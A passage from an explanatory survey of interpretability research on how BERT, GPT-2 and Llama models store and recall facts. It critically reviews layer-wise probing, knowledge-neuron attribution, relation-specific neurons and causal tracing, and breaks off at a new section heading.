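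The published numbers fit only this second reading. T-REx scores rise with depth, so the highest of the 12 layer averages would be layer 12's 29, but the paper gives 34. Taking the maximum for each relation and then averaging wouldn't give 34 either, because only three of the 41 relations do better before layer 12. Those three would each have to drop about 68 points between their best layer and layer 12 to produce an average gap of five points.

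The extended paper supports the fact-by-fact reading. There, Wallat and colleagues call a fact forgotten if some layer of BERT answers it and no layer of the fine-tuned model does, and learned in the opposite case. They give both numbers as shares of what BERT knew. If the totals in the first paper also count fact by fact, then

total after fine-tuning = total before × (1 − forgotten + learned)

For T-REx, this formula gives 16 and 19 for the two question-answering models and 28 for the ranking model, close to the published totals of 15, 19 and 29. It fails for two models fine-tuned on mask filling, giving 33 and 29 when the published totals are 23 and 21. Those two models or their heads may have changed between the versions.

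Counting this way also inflates the total, because each fact gets 12 chances. If 12 heads guessed independently and each had a 2% chance of being right, at least one would be right on about 21% of the prompts. The real effect must be smaller, because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and BERT's heads are therefore far from independent. But some of the facts "stored in intermediate layers" will still be lucky guesses, and the study has no control to show how many. One possible control would be to count how often a wrong object of the right kind, such as Chicago for Rocky Balboa, comes first at some layer.

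### What fine-tuning does to the curve

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a new task and can change the weights in every layer. Wallat and colleagues compared BERT with six fine-tuned versions. One was trained on the MSMarco collection to rank web passages by their relevance to a query. Two were trained to find the answer to a question in a given passage, using two editions of the SQuAD dataset, the second of which adds 50,000 unanswerable questions. One was trained to recognize names of people, places and organizations. The last two continued BERT's training in filling in masked words, one on text from MSMarco and the other on text from SQuAD.

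The first three number columns below show T-REx results read at the mask. The fourth is the share of the 41 relations that do better before layer 12. The last is the loss on masked words in ordinary Wikipedia text, where lower is better.

| Fine-tuned for | Layer 12 of 12 | All layers | Missing at layer 12 | Relations better earlier | Masked-word loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (BERT) | 29 | 34 | 15% | 7% | 2.12 |
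| Ranking | 23 | 29 | 21% | 2% | 2.06 |
| Mask filling, MSMarco | 14 | 21 | 33% | 10% | 1.93 |
| Mask filling, SQuAD | 15 | 23 | 35% | 12% | 1.76 |
| Questions, SQuAD 2 | 10 | 19 | 47% | 17% | 2.78 |
| Questions, SQuAD 1 | 6 | 15 | 60% | 43% | 2.93 |
| Recognizing names | – | – | – | 26% | 3.76 |

The curves for all the models nearly coincide up to layer 6 of 12 and then separate. The ranking model stays closest to BERT, and the question-answering and name-recognition models fall well below it. Wallat and colleagues suggest that ranking depends on knowing which things are related, whereas a model that finds answers in a passage can rely on the passage. That is plausible but untested. The lack of change in the lower layers also means less than it seems to, because their scores are low in BERT as well and could not have fallen much.

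After training on questions or names, the hidden states at layer 12 are worse for predicting any masked word, including words that have nothing to do with facts. A lower P@1 could therefore mean that the model is no longer set up to predict a word at the mask, even if the weights that link Ireland to Dublin have hardly changed. The masked-word losses partly support this explanation over the alternative that the new task overwrites facts in the last layers.

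This can't be the full explanation, because the two mask-filling models have a lower loss than BERT, yet their P@1 at layer 12 is only about half of BERT's. They were trained on the same task as before, with only the text changed. Wallat and colleagues propose that BERT has limited room for facts and drops those that the new text doesn't repeat. Another possibility is that the model still has the fact but now ranks other words higher after "was born in". P@1 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since an object that slips from first place to second counts the same as one that disappears.

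The figures for learned facts suggest that such changes in preference are common. On Google-RE, the first question-answering model got about 230 facts right that BERT had missed, equal to 28% of the number BERT got right. But the extended paper's rough search of SQuAD found passages naming both subject and object for only 0.51% of the Google-RE facts, or about 28. Even if the search missed many, most of the 230 can't have come from SQuAD. A model that guesses a different set of cities after fine-tuning will be right about different people. Likewise, some of the 68% of Google-RE facts that this model "forgot" may have been guesses.

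### Why the mask favours the last layers

BERT learned to predict masked words from the output of layer 12, and LAMA tests the same skill. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that good scores in the last layers partly reflect this skill. The steep rise in scores after layer 8 could therefore show where BERT uses the information it has gathered to choose a word, regardless of which layers store the fact.

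Readings at the mask also cannot show whether attention copied the fact there from the subject, where a probe might have found it several layers earlier. Finding out would require probing the last subject token as well, which the study did not do.

LAMA tests only facts whose object is a single token, and BERT's vocabulary has single tokens mostly for common words. The test therefore includes London as a birthplace but leaves out New York. Common names are easier to guess, and the curve doesn't show at which layer longer names become readable.

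The heads could also have learned some of the test facts, because both T-REx and WikiText-2 draw on Wikipedia. Even a small part of Wikipedia can overlap with T-REx. SQuAD covers some 500 Wikipedia articles, and the search of it found both names for 11.1% of the T-REx facts. Since all 12 heads trained on the same text, learning these facts wouldn't by itself make scores rise with depth, but it might raise them most in layers whose hidden states identify the subject clearly. A control task like those used to calculate selectivity would have helped to measure this effect.

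The wording of the training text also matters. Wallat and colleagues trained BERT for ten rounds on the LAMA facts. When they used the test templates as training sentences, P@1 on T-REx rose from 0.29 to 0.87. When they used the longer passages that the facts came from, it rose only to 0.36, and on Google-RE only from 0.10 to 0.17. They attribute the difference to BERT's limited capacity, since the passages contain many other facts. But training on the templates also exposes BERT to the exact test sentences, so the result fits equally well with BERT having trouble recalling a fact when the wording changes.

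### Does grammar come before meaning?

Wallat and colleagues contrast facts, which they found become easier to read in later layers, with grammar, which earlier studies had found in BERT's lower layers. The best-known source for the finding about grammar is *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019). It claims that BERT's layers follow an order similar to the stages older language software often used: labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on, then working out the structure of the sentence, then who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference).

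Tenney and colleagues tested eight labelling tasks on frozen BERT models. For each task, the probe saw only the hidden states of the words to be labelled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT. They trained a series of probes, the first with access only to the starting vectors, the next also to layer 1, and so on up to all 24 layers of BERT-large. The gain from layer n is

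g(n) = score with layers up to n − score with layers up to n−1

and the "expected layer" of a task is the centre of mass of these gains.

Their second measure used a probe that had access to every layer at once and learned how much weight to give each. They report that parts of speech came first on both measures, followed by sentence structure, semantic roles and coreference. BERT-base showed the same general order at similar relative depths.

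The order holds only on average. In a sentence that begins "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. After they had labelled it as the thing being smoked (beaten), they changed "place" to "organization", since Toronto here is a sports team. Information about meaning thus corrected an earlier, simpler decision. Tenney and colleagues also found that information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over nearly the whole network.

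This last finding undermines the expected layer as a measure. If a task's gains are spread evenly over layers 1 to 4 of 24, its expected layer is 2.5, and if they are spread evenly over all 24, it is 12.5. The second task looks much later, though both start to gain at layer 1. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) make this objection with statistics in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?* Expected layers correlate strongly with the traditional order of the tasks (r = 0.93), but so does the evenness of the gains (|r| = 0.87). The learned layer weights, the second measure, correlate only weakly with the order (r = 0.32, p = 0.44). For every task, the largest gain comes in the first four layers, and for six of the eight, in layer 1.

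The mix of test examples can also change the order of tasks by layer. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, sorted examples by how many words the probe had to span to assign a label. In BERT-base, longer spans generally raised the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, grammatical dependencies and relation classification. Among examples of similar length, dependencies had a lower expected layer than name recognition, but they have a higher one if the dependency examples are all long and the names short. By varying the mix of lengths, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

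Niu and colleagues also reanalysed a study by Jawahar and colleagues, who had probed each layer of BERT-base separately on ten tasks. That study led to the popular summary that BERT represents surface features in its lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. Surface features, such as sentence length, peak early. Without them, the rank correlation between a task's supposed level and its best layer drops from 0.60 to 0.27. For identifying a sentence's tense, the scores of layers 6 and 11 (of 12) differ by only 0.3 percentage points, so small changes in the scores could shift the best layer by several layers.

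They then built a probe that learns which tokens and layers to weight for each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The correlation for syntax and meaning fell to 0.13. The layer with the most weight varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of more than one layer on six of the ten tasks. The choice of token varied much less. For tense, the probe relied on the verb at nearly every layer, and for the number of the subject it relied on the subject noun. The information was therefore much easier to locate by word than by layer.

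McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) write in *When Models Know More Than They Say* that later work has complicated the layered picture, including a study that found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers. Their experiments with Llama 3 models show that a clear rise in probe scores with depth can mislead. Probes for passages with parallel phrasing scored about 0.73 in the early layers and above 0.90 in later ones, but a baseline that used only the distance between the passages, and no hidden states, scored 0.98.

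Only part of the critique of the grammar results applies to BERTnesia. The late rise in P@1 is large, whereas many of the differences between syntax and meaning are tiny. The rise also comes from separate scores for each layer, not from averaged layer numbers. But the objection about distance applies, because LAMA's templates differ in how many words separate the subject from the mask, and Wallat and colleagues did not control for this. A relation that becomes readable late may do so because of its template.

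In the extended paper, Wallat and colleagues also use the layer order to explain why facts appear late. They note that coreference, the matching of different mentions of an entity, is centred around layer 16 of 24 in BERT-large, and suggest that BERT must do this matching before it can attach facts to the entity. But "The capital of Ireland is __" mentions Ireland only once, so there is nothing to match. Matching mentions may help BERT learn facts during training, but that wouldn't explain why a trained model needs nine or more layers to fill in this blank.

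## Do single neurons in BERT's upper layers hold facts?

BERTnesia showed that most facts become readable at the mask after layer 8 of 12, but not which weights supply them. Dai and colleagues searched BERT's MLP sublayers for neurons that raise the probability of a fact's correct object, and called them knowledge neurons. Their search builds on the idea that each neuron in an MLP sublayer detects a pattern and adds a vector in response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) had tested this idea on another model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*.

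### MLP sublayers as key-value memories

For an input x and a non-linear function f, the output m of an MLP sublayer is a sum over its D neurons. Geva and colleagues mostly leave out the constant offsets b and c, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes:

m = f(x·k(1) + b(1)) v(1) + … + f(x·k(D) + b(D)) v(D) + c

Neuron i has a key k(i) from the first matrix and a value v(i) from the second. The key determines which inputs activate the neuron, and the neuron adds the value vector, scaled by its activation.

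An invented sublayer with two neurons shows how this could store a fact. The first number in x is 1 if the prompt is about Ireland, and the second is 1 if the answer should be a capital. The function f turns negative numbers into 0. Neuron A has the key (2, 2) and the offset −3, and its value adds 0.6 along a "Dublin" direction. Neuron B has the key (0, 1) and no offset, and its value adds 0.2 along "Dublin" and 0.2 along "Paris".

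| Prompt asks for | x | A | B | Added along "Dublin" | Added along "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Ireland | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Capital of France | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Language of Ireland | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only neuron A links Ireland to Dublin. Neuron B responds to the relation between a country and its capital, and makes capitals in general more likely. But switching off either neuron makes "Dublin" less likely, so a search that measures only this effect would pick out both.

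Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model that reads from left to right and was trained on Wikipedia text. For each of 160 random neurons, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as text ending in the word "substitutes". In layers 10 to 16, they were more often about meaning. One neuron in layer 10 responded to text about being part of something, which is close to a relation.

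Patterns of this kind may depend on the dataset used to find them. *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023) describes an experiment on BERT in which a unit's apparent meaning changed with the dataset that supplied the sentences. Geva and colleagues took all their examples from one dataset.

The evidence is weaker for values than for keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of the vocabulary and checked whether the top word was the next word in the neuron's most activating example. It almost never was in layers 1 to 10, and the rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, which is far above the chance rate of 0.0004% but leaves most neurons without a clear prediction. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the top word for the layer's whole output differed from the top word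 of every neuron in it. An MLP sublayer can therefore work as a memory without storing each item in its own neuron.

### How the search for knowledge neurons works

Dai and colleagues start from a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is __" and score each neuron's contribution to the answer. Let P(w) be the probability of "Dublin" when a neuron at the mask has the activation w, and let w̄ be its normal activation. The score uses integrated gradients, a method that adds up the slope P′ of this probability as the activation rises from 0 to w̄:

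score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

In practice, they approximate the integral with 20 steps:

score ≈ (w̄/20) × [P′(w̄/20) + P′(2w̄/20) + … + P′(w̄)]

The slope at w̄ alone could be misleading, because it is close to 0 if the probability of "Dublin" has already levelled off, even if the neuron did much to raise that probability. If only this neuron changes, the integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from switching the neuron off. If switching it off lowers the probability from 0.50 to 0.35, its score is 0.15.

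BERT-base has 36,864 MLP neurons, so scoring them one at a time over 20 steps and nine prompts would take more than 6 million slope calculations. The reported search time was only 13.3 seconds per fact, so Dai and colleagues probably raised all the neurons in a layer together, which yields all their slopes in one pass. If so, each score is a neuron's share of the layer's joint effect and can differ from the drop that neuron causes alone.

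For each prompt, Dai and colleagues keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. They then keep only those that pass for more than 70% of the prompts expressing the same fact, to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's grammar or wording. For each relation, they adjust the 70% threshold in steps of five percentage points until the average number of neurons per fact is between two and five.

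The search used BERT-base-cased, which distinguishes capital letters. The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of reworded templates for relations in T-REx. Dropping relations with fewer than four templates left 34 relations, 27,738 facts and 253,448 prompts. The baseline used the same filters but scored each neuron by its activation.

| | Knowledge neurons | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
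| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, neurons set to 0 | −29.03% | −1.47% |
| Change in the correct answer's probability, activations doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The procedure forces the average number of neurons per fact to lie between two and five, so the figure of 4.13 is not evidence of how compactly BERT stores facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) left the filter at 70% and found that BERT's average ranged from 0.17 to 28.99 neurons per fact, depending on the relation.

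The effects of suppression and amplification are more informative, but they are relative changes. A 29% cut would lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36, and "Dublin" could easily still rank first. We should also expect some effect, because the search selects neurons for their influence on this same probability.

The overlaps are the best evidence that the neurons are specific to something. Facts with the same relation share about 30% of their neurons, while facts with different relations share almost none. The shared neurons can't be specific to Ireland. They may resemble neuron B in the example or favour an object that both facts share, such as English as a native language.

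Dai and colleagues also measured the neurons' activations on web text. Activations averaged 0.485 on sentences that named a fact's subject and object, and 0.019 on sentences that named only the subject. But the mask replaced the object in the first group and a random word in the second, so a neuron that becomes active whenever the missing word is a city would produce the same difference.

The examples for Ireland avoid this problem, because the mask always replaces "Dublin". The average activation of the two neurons for the fact was 6.36 and 5.77 on the two sentences that activated them most, and 1.27 and −0.30 on the two that activated them least. But both top sentences contain the phrase "capital and largest city", so the neurons may respond to that phrase regardless of the country.

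### Why the neurons are mostly in the top layers

Most of the knowledge neurons were in BERT's topmost layers. This seems to agree with BERTnesia, but both studies measured only at the mask. Dai and colleagues didn't score neurons at the last subject token, so their search would miss any that add information there. Even at the mask, a neuron can't respond to Ireland until attention has brought information about Ireland to that position.

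Studies that search more broadly find relevant neurons in lower layers. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for neurons that contribute to the prediction in GPT-2 and Llama, and for the neurons that activate them. It reports that features from neurons in shallow and middle layers activate the deep neurons tied to the answer. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* found candidate single-entity neurons in the early layers of all seven models it tested, which came from five model families. These studies show that the choice of what to measure affects which layers appear important, but they examined other models, so they don't show that BERT's facts are in its lower layers.

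### The same method finds grammar

Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammatical agreement. In "Carl cures those horses", the word "those" must match the plural noun "horses". They took 283 pairs of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun, placed each pair in 1,000 sentences, and searched BERT for neurons that favour the correct determiner.

The search identified the same neuron, in layer 10 of 12, for every pair with "these" or "those", and another neuron, in layer 11, for most pairs with "this" or "that". It identified neither for pairs of the opposite number. Setting the plural neuron to 0 also made "two", "several" and other plural words less likely, although the search had not used them. By Dai and colleagues' measures, these neurons were about as localized as those for facts.

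This result exposes a weakness in the paraphrase filter. Dai and colleagues assumed that sufficiently varied prompts would share only the neurons for a fact. But the neurons Niu and colleagues found passed the filter on 1,000 different sentences and have nothing to do with facts. Prompts with the same missing word can share any neuron that makes that word more likely. Every prompt for Ireland's capital has the answer "Dublin", so the filter could also keep neurons that make the word "Dublin", or capitals in general, more likely.

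The grammar neurons don't match the grammatical rule exactly either. Switching off the plural neuron made "scattered" less likely, though English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered showers". The word is more common before plural nouns. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP neurons hold patterns of word use that can look like linguistic or factual categories but aren't knowledge. They add that the neurons have little effect on which determiner BERT prefers, since switching them off reversed its preference for the correct one in at most 5.2% of cases.

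Niu and colleagues' argument from layers is less convincing. They found the grammar neurons in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and take this as a sign that one mechanism may handle both. But they also scored neurons only at the mask, which could explain why both kinds appeared in late layers.

Their own lists of neurons for GPT-2 small suggest the same. GPT-2 has to predict the noun from the determiner, and in a phrase like "those guys" the determiner is the last prompt token, where the search scores neurons. For regular nouns, 21 of the 30 neurons listed are in layer 1 of 12. With an adjective in between, as in "those lucky guys", only 1 of 25 is in that layer. The contrast is smaller for irregular nouns, at 4 of 18 compared with 2 of 23. This is probably because neurons in layer 1 can respond to the determiner directly when it is at the scored token, but otherwise attention has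 to bring the information there first. In a factual prompt, the subject is usually some distance from the mask.

### Do the neurons store the answer or help to select it?

*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further than Niu and colleagues and argues that knowledge neurons store no facts. It ran the attribution method on 20 prompts in the last layer of a 12-layer model. Eight neurons ranked in the top 20 for nearly every prompt, whether the answer was "Paris" or "Jupiter". Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to 0 raised the probability of the correct answer by an average of 8.0 percentage points. The paper concludes that attention supplies the fact and that these neurons influence whether it reaches the output, partly by favouring function words such as "the".

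Judging by the neuron numbers, the model is probably GPT-2 small. Four of the eight neurons also appear in Niu and colleagues' lists for that model's last layer, three for masculine pronouns and one for singular verbs. This overlap supports the view that the neurons are not specific to facts. Extending that conclusion to BERT would be premature, because facts with different relations shared only 0.09 neurons there, and suppressing neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer. *Darkness Visible* also tested few prompts, and it switched off 20 neurons in one layer instead of about four across the model.

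Defenders of knowledge neurons can reasonably reply to the grammar result that a search for neurons that affect the missing word should find grammar neurons when the sentences test grammar, and that BERT has enough neurons for both grammar and facts. The neurons found for different relations overlap little, and they respond more strongly to sentences that state the fact, which suggests that they do more than adjust grammar. Weights can also store an association learned from word statistics, even if Niu and colleagues would not call it knowledge.

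The small effect on BERT's choices is harder to answer. Each fact could be spread over many neurons, so that switching off four leaves most of it intact, but this explanation drops the most striking part of the original claim, that a handful of neurons is responsible. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives a general reason to drop it, which is that models often store more facts than they have neurons, so one neuron must serve several facts. In BERT-base, 27,738 facts with 4.13 neurons each come to about three facts per neuron if the facts are spread evenly over all 12 layers, and about 12 if they are confined to the top three. The paper proposes studying the features of a sparse autoencoder, which combine the activity of many neurons, instead of single neurons.

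Suppressing a neuron also doesn't show whether it stores a fact or amplifies one stored elsewhere. A neuron in layer 10 of 12 might have a key that matches Ireland and a value that adds "Dublin", so that its weights hold the association. Or its key might match a weak "Dublin" signal that earlier layers have brought to the mask, so that the neuron only strengthens their answer. Switching it off lowers the probability of "Dublin" either way. The experiments therefore show that BERT uses these neurons to produce the answer, but not that the neurons store it. To tell the two apart, researchers could remove any trace of "Dublin" from the neuron's input and check whether it still responds to Ireland.

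### Neurons for relations in larger models

Since facts with the same relation share knowledge neurons, some neurons might represent the relation itself. Dai and colleagues found early evidence of this. For each of four relations, they set to 0 the values of the 20 neurons that appeared most often across its facts. Zeroing the birthplace neurons raised BERT's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the answers, by 106.6% for birthplaces and 1.1% for other relations.

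Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons specific to one relation in Meta's Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, which have 32 and 40 layers. They tested 12 relations, including a company's chief executive and a star's constellation. For each relation, they averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens of a prompt and ranked neurons by how well this average separated that relation's prompts from the others. They took the top 3,000 as the relation's neurons. They count every output of the three matrices in each MLP sublayer as a neuron, so 3,000 is about 0.4% of the smaller model's total.

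They then set these neurons to 0 and tested 50 more facts per relation, whose subjects had not appeared in the search. Accuracy fell clearly for most relations, while setting 3,000 random neurons to 0 made little difference. The drop on new subjects suggests that the neurons hold something more general than single facts, because a neuron that links only Ireland to Dublin would not affect the answer for Kenya.

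Most of the relation neurons were in the middle layers, whereas the neurons found in BERT were mostly in the top layers. Liu and colleagues used a different model, defined neurons differently and measured different tokens, so the difference in layers can't be attributed to any one of these changes.

Few relations depend on a small set of neurons. For constellations, switching off 50 neurons cut accuracy from 80% to 50%, but for occupations the smaller model still answered about 20% correctly with 50,000 switched off. Neurons can also compensate for one another. The smaller model answered 103 prompts correctly with 1,000 neurons off but not with 3,000, yet switching off only the additional 2,000 made it fail on just 25 of them. Facts that the models still recalled with 3,000 neurons off tended to occur more often in a large public collection of text, used as a stand-in for Llama-2's training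 data. The difference was statistically significant only in the larger model (p = 0.03, compared with 0.11 in the smaller one).

The "relation-specific" neurons are also less specific than their name suggests. In the smaller model, the relations "mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, perhaps because the two sets of facts were mostly about the same people. Switching off the neurons for an athlete's sport made answers about the athlete's position worse, and answers for some relations improved when another relation's neurons were switched off.

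The prompts for a relation also share their wording. A neuron that responds to the letters "CEO" would separate questions about chief executives from all others, even for new companies, without representing the relation. Liu and colleagues translated the test prompts into five languages. Switching off the neurons found with English prompts lowered accuracy in nearly all of these languages, which is hard to explain if the neurons respond only to English words. In the larger model, however, switching off the neurons for a landmark's country eliminated correct answers in English but not in German, so at least some of those neurons seem tied to a language.

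If a model combines relation neurons with entity neurons like those in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, it may not need a neuron for each fact. This is still a conjecture because the two studies examined different models and neither traced how the signals combine.

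## Which hidden states does GPT-2 need to recall a fact?

A probe can find "Dublin" in a hidden state that the model never uses, and switching off a neuron can make "Dublin" less likely for many reasons besides the loss of the fact. Another kind of experiment corrupts the input, then restores one hidden state at a time to its original value. Restoring most states has little effect, so a state that brings back the right answer must carry information the answer depends on.

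In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues developed this idea into a method called causal tracing and applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted the method from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Vig and colleagues had already used causal mediation analysis to find neurons that contribute to gender bias in language models.

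### Three runs of one prompt

GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". It splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so the prompt has seven tokens. The last subject token is "le", and the model predicts the answer at "downtown". Each token has one hidden state at each of the 48 layers, which gives 336 hidden states to test.

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researchers save all 336 states.

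The corrupted run adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, before layer 1. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's starting vectors. The other tokens' starting vectors are unchanged, but every state that draws on the subject differs, so the model will probably not answer "Seattle".

The restored run uses the noisy subject again but replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with its saved clean version. The model computes everything after that point as usual. The probability of "Seattle" is recorded, and the run is repeated for the next state.

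Let P be the probability of the correct object in the clean run, P\* its probability in the corrupted run, and P\*(i, n) its probability when the researchers restore token i after layer n. Then

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of the state at token i after layer n = P\*(i, n) − P\*

The numbers below are invented.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.60 | – |
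| Corrupted | 0.10 | – |
| "le" restored after layer 16 of 48 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| "is" restored after layer 16 of 48 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| "downtown" restored after layer 48 of 48 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The total effect is 0.50, and restoring "le" recovers 70% of it. Restoring "downtown" after the last layer necessarily recovers all of it, because the decoding head uses only that state. Indirect effects can't be treated as shares of the total, because the same information can pass through more than one state. Here, the effects of "le" and "downtown" add up to 0.85.

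Restoring a hidden state can show that it is enough to recover some of the answer, but not that the model needs it. If the states at "Need" and "le" both carried the information that later layers use, restoring either one might work, even though the model could do without one of them.

The effect of the repair also depends on the layer where it is made. Before layer 1, a clean "le" is only a fragment of a word, because attention has not yet brought in "Space" and "Need". After layer 48, the repair has exactly zero effect, because no later layer is left to use it. The effect at "le" therefore peaks somewhere in between, when "le" has gathered much of the information the answer requires and the later tokens have not yet finished using it. The weights that supplied the fact may be several layers below that peak.

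### An early site and a late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, taken from CounterFact, a dataset they built for the same paper. For each fact, they let the model continue a template and kept the text if it named the correct object before any other capitalized word. They used everything before the object as the prompt, so some prompts include words the model generated. They repeated each trace with ten samples of noise.

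The correct object's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. The published average total effect is 18.6 percentage points. The table gives the largest average indirect effects, also in percentage points. The paper numbers layers from 0, so its layer 15 is layer 16 of 48 here. The last effect in the table is the difference between the restored and corrupted probabilities in the paper's appendix.

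| What they restored | Token | Peak layer | Average indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token | 16 of 48 | 8.7 |
| Ten neighbouring MLP outputs | Last subject token | 18 of 48 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Last subject token | – | 1.6 |
| Ten neighbouring attention outputs | Answer position | 33 of 48 (centre) | 8.0 |

The paper finds strong effects at the answer position in the last layers, which it calls the late site. This was expected, but the early site, at the last subject token about a third of the way through the model, was a discovery. Restoring a single hidden state there recovers nearly half of the total effect, even though the other subject tokens remain corrupted. MLP outputs matter about four times as much as attention outputs at this token, while attention matters more at the answer position.

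The appendix is inconsistent with the main result for single states. In the appendix, restoring the state at the peak layer raises the average probability to 15.0%, an effect of only 6.5 points. The appendix gives the same 15.0% for the MLP outputs, where it matches the published effect, so the figure for single states may be a copying error.

When Meng and colleagues chose the best layer at the last subject token separately for each prompt, the average probability rose to 19.5%. Choosing the best group of MLP outputs anywhere in the prompt raised it to 23.6%, close to the 27.0% from the clean run. Picking the best of many noisy measurements inflates both figures, as it did the all-layer totals in BERTnesia, but the increases are large enough to suggest that the best place to intervene varies from fact to fact.

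The decisive token isn't always the last one in the name. When GPT-2 XL recalls that Microsoft developed NTFS, a file system, the MLP sublayers at the final letter matter most, but for Windows Media Player, the word "Windows" matters and the end of the name does not. The model's prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seems to depend mainly on the title "Madame". A French title suggests a French city, so the model may have guessed the answer without knowing anything about her. In another trace, no part of the name was decisive, and the model seems to have guessed from the word "performing" that a musician plays the piano. Causal tracing picks up whatever information produces the right answer, including such clues.

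### Cutting off the MLP sublayers

Restoring clean MLP outputs doesn't show that those sublayers hold the fact, because each clean output depends on a clean input, which may already contain information from lower layers. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested restoring a hidden state while preventing the MLP sublayers from responding to it.

They ran the corrupted prompt and saved the MLP outputs at one subject token. Then they ran it again and restored that token's clean state after layer n, as in an ordinary trace. But in the layers above n, they replaced the MLP outputs at that token with the saved ones, while the attention sublayers ran normally. If the restored state still recovered the answer, the later MLP sublayers at that token were not necessary for the recovery.

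States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Freezing attention instead produced no similar change with depth. A clean state at a low layer thus seems to identify the Space Needle without yet containing the information the model will use at the answer position. The MLP sublayers in the middle layers add that information, after which the model needs no further MLP processing at that token.

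From this, Meng and colleagues propose that middle MLP sublayers take in a representation of the subject and add memorized properties of it, and that attention later copies those properties to the answer position. They also suggest that any of these sublayers could hold a given fact. To test this, they rewrote facts by editing a single sublayer's weights. Later work questions what such edits reveal about storage.

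The cut-off test also has a weakness. The model computed the frozen outputs from a noisy name, so adding them to a clean state may push it towards the wrong subject. A state restored after layer 5 of 48 receives 43 of these outputs, compared with 18 for a state restored after layer 30, so this interference alone could weaken the effect of restoration most at the low layers. Freezing attention creates the same imbalance but not the same result, which suggests that interference isn't the full explanation. However, corrupted MLP outputs may do more harm than corrupted attention outputs.

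Even without interference, the test doesn't show whether the MLP sublayers add "Seattle" itself or only identify the tower so that later layers can look up the city.

### Noise and the width of the window

Causal tracing needs strong noise. When Meng and colleagues reduced the noise's standard deviation to that of the starting vectors, the total effect became very small, so restoring any hidden state could recover little. Effects were also smaller, but still large enough to trace, with uniform noise and with random vectors that had the same average and correlations as real starting vectors.

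They also added noise to the token after the subject, to check whether the last subject token stands out merely because it is the last corrupted token. The effects weakened somewhat but stayed concentrated at the last subject token, so the early site doesn't depend on exactly where the noise ends.

But all these variants feed the model random vectors, and it may react to them in ways that no real name would cause. Replacing "Space Needle" with "Eiffel Tower" would be a more natural corruption. The test would then be whether restoring one state changes the answer from "Paris" to "Seattle". This test would also be stricter, because with noise, a state that only identified the subject as an American landmark could make "Seattle" more likely and so have a positive indirect effect.

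The results for MLP and attention sublayers also depend on how many layers are restored together. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the output of one MLP or attention sublayer generally had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time, from four layers below the centre to five above it. The window with the strongest MLP effect spans layers 14 to 23 of 48, about a fifth of the model.

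Restoring such a window can make a layer seem important when it contributes nothing. Suppose that only the MLP sublayers of layers 16 and 20 matter, and that restoring one without the other has no effect. Every window centred on layers 15 to 20 then works equally well, because each includes both. The middle of that range falls between layers 17 and 18, neither of which contributes.

Single sublayers have a negligible effect, which Meng and colleagues take to mean that the decisive information builds up over several layers. The main tracing results therefore give reason to assign a typical fact to a region of the model, but not to one MLP sublayer.

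The 8.7 points for a hidden state and the 6.6 points for MLP outputs also can't be compared directly, because of the width of the window. The restored hidden state contains everything added by the layers up to 16, whereas the window contains the outputs of ten MLP layers, some from above layer 16. Comparing MLP and attention outputs at the same token is fairer, because both used windows of ten layers.

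### A change of wording moves the peak

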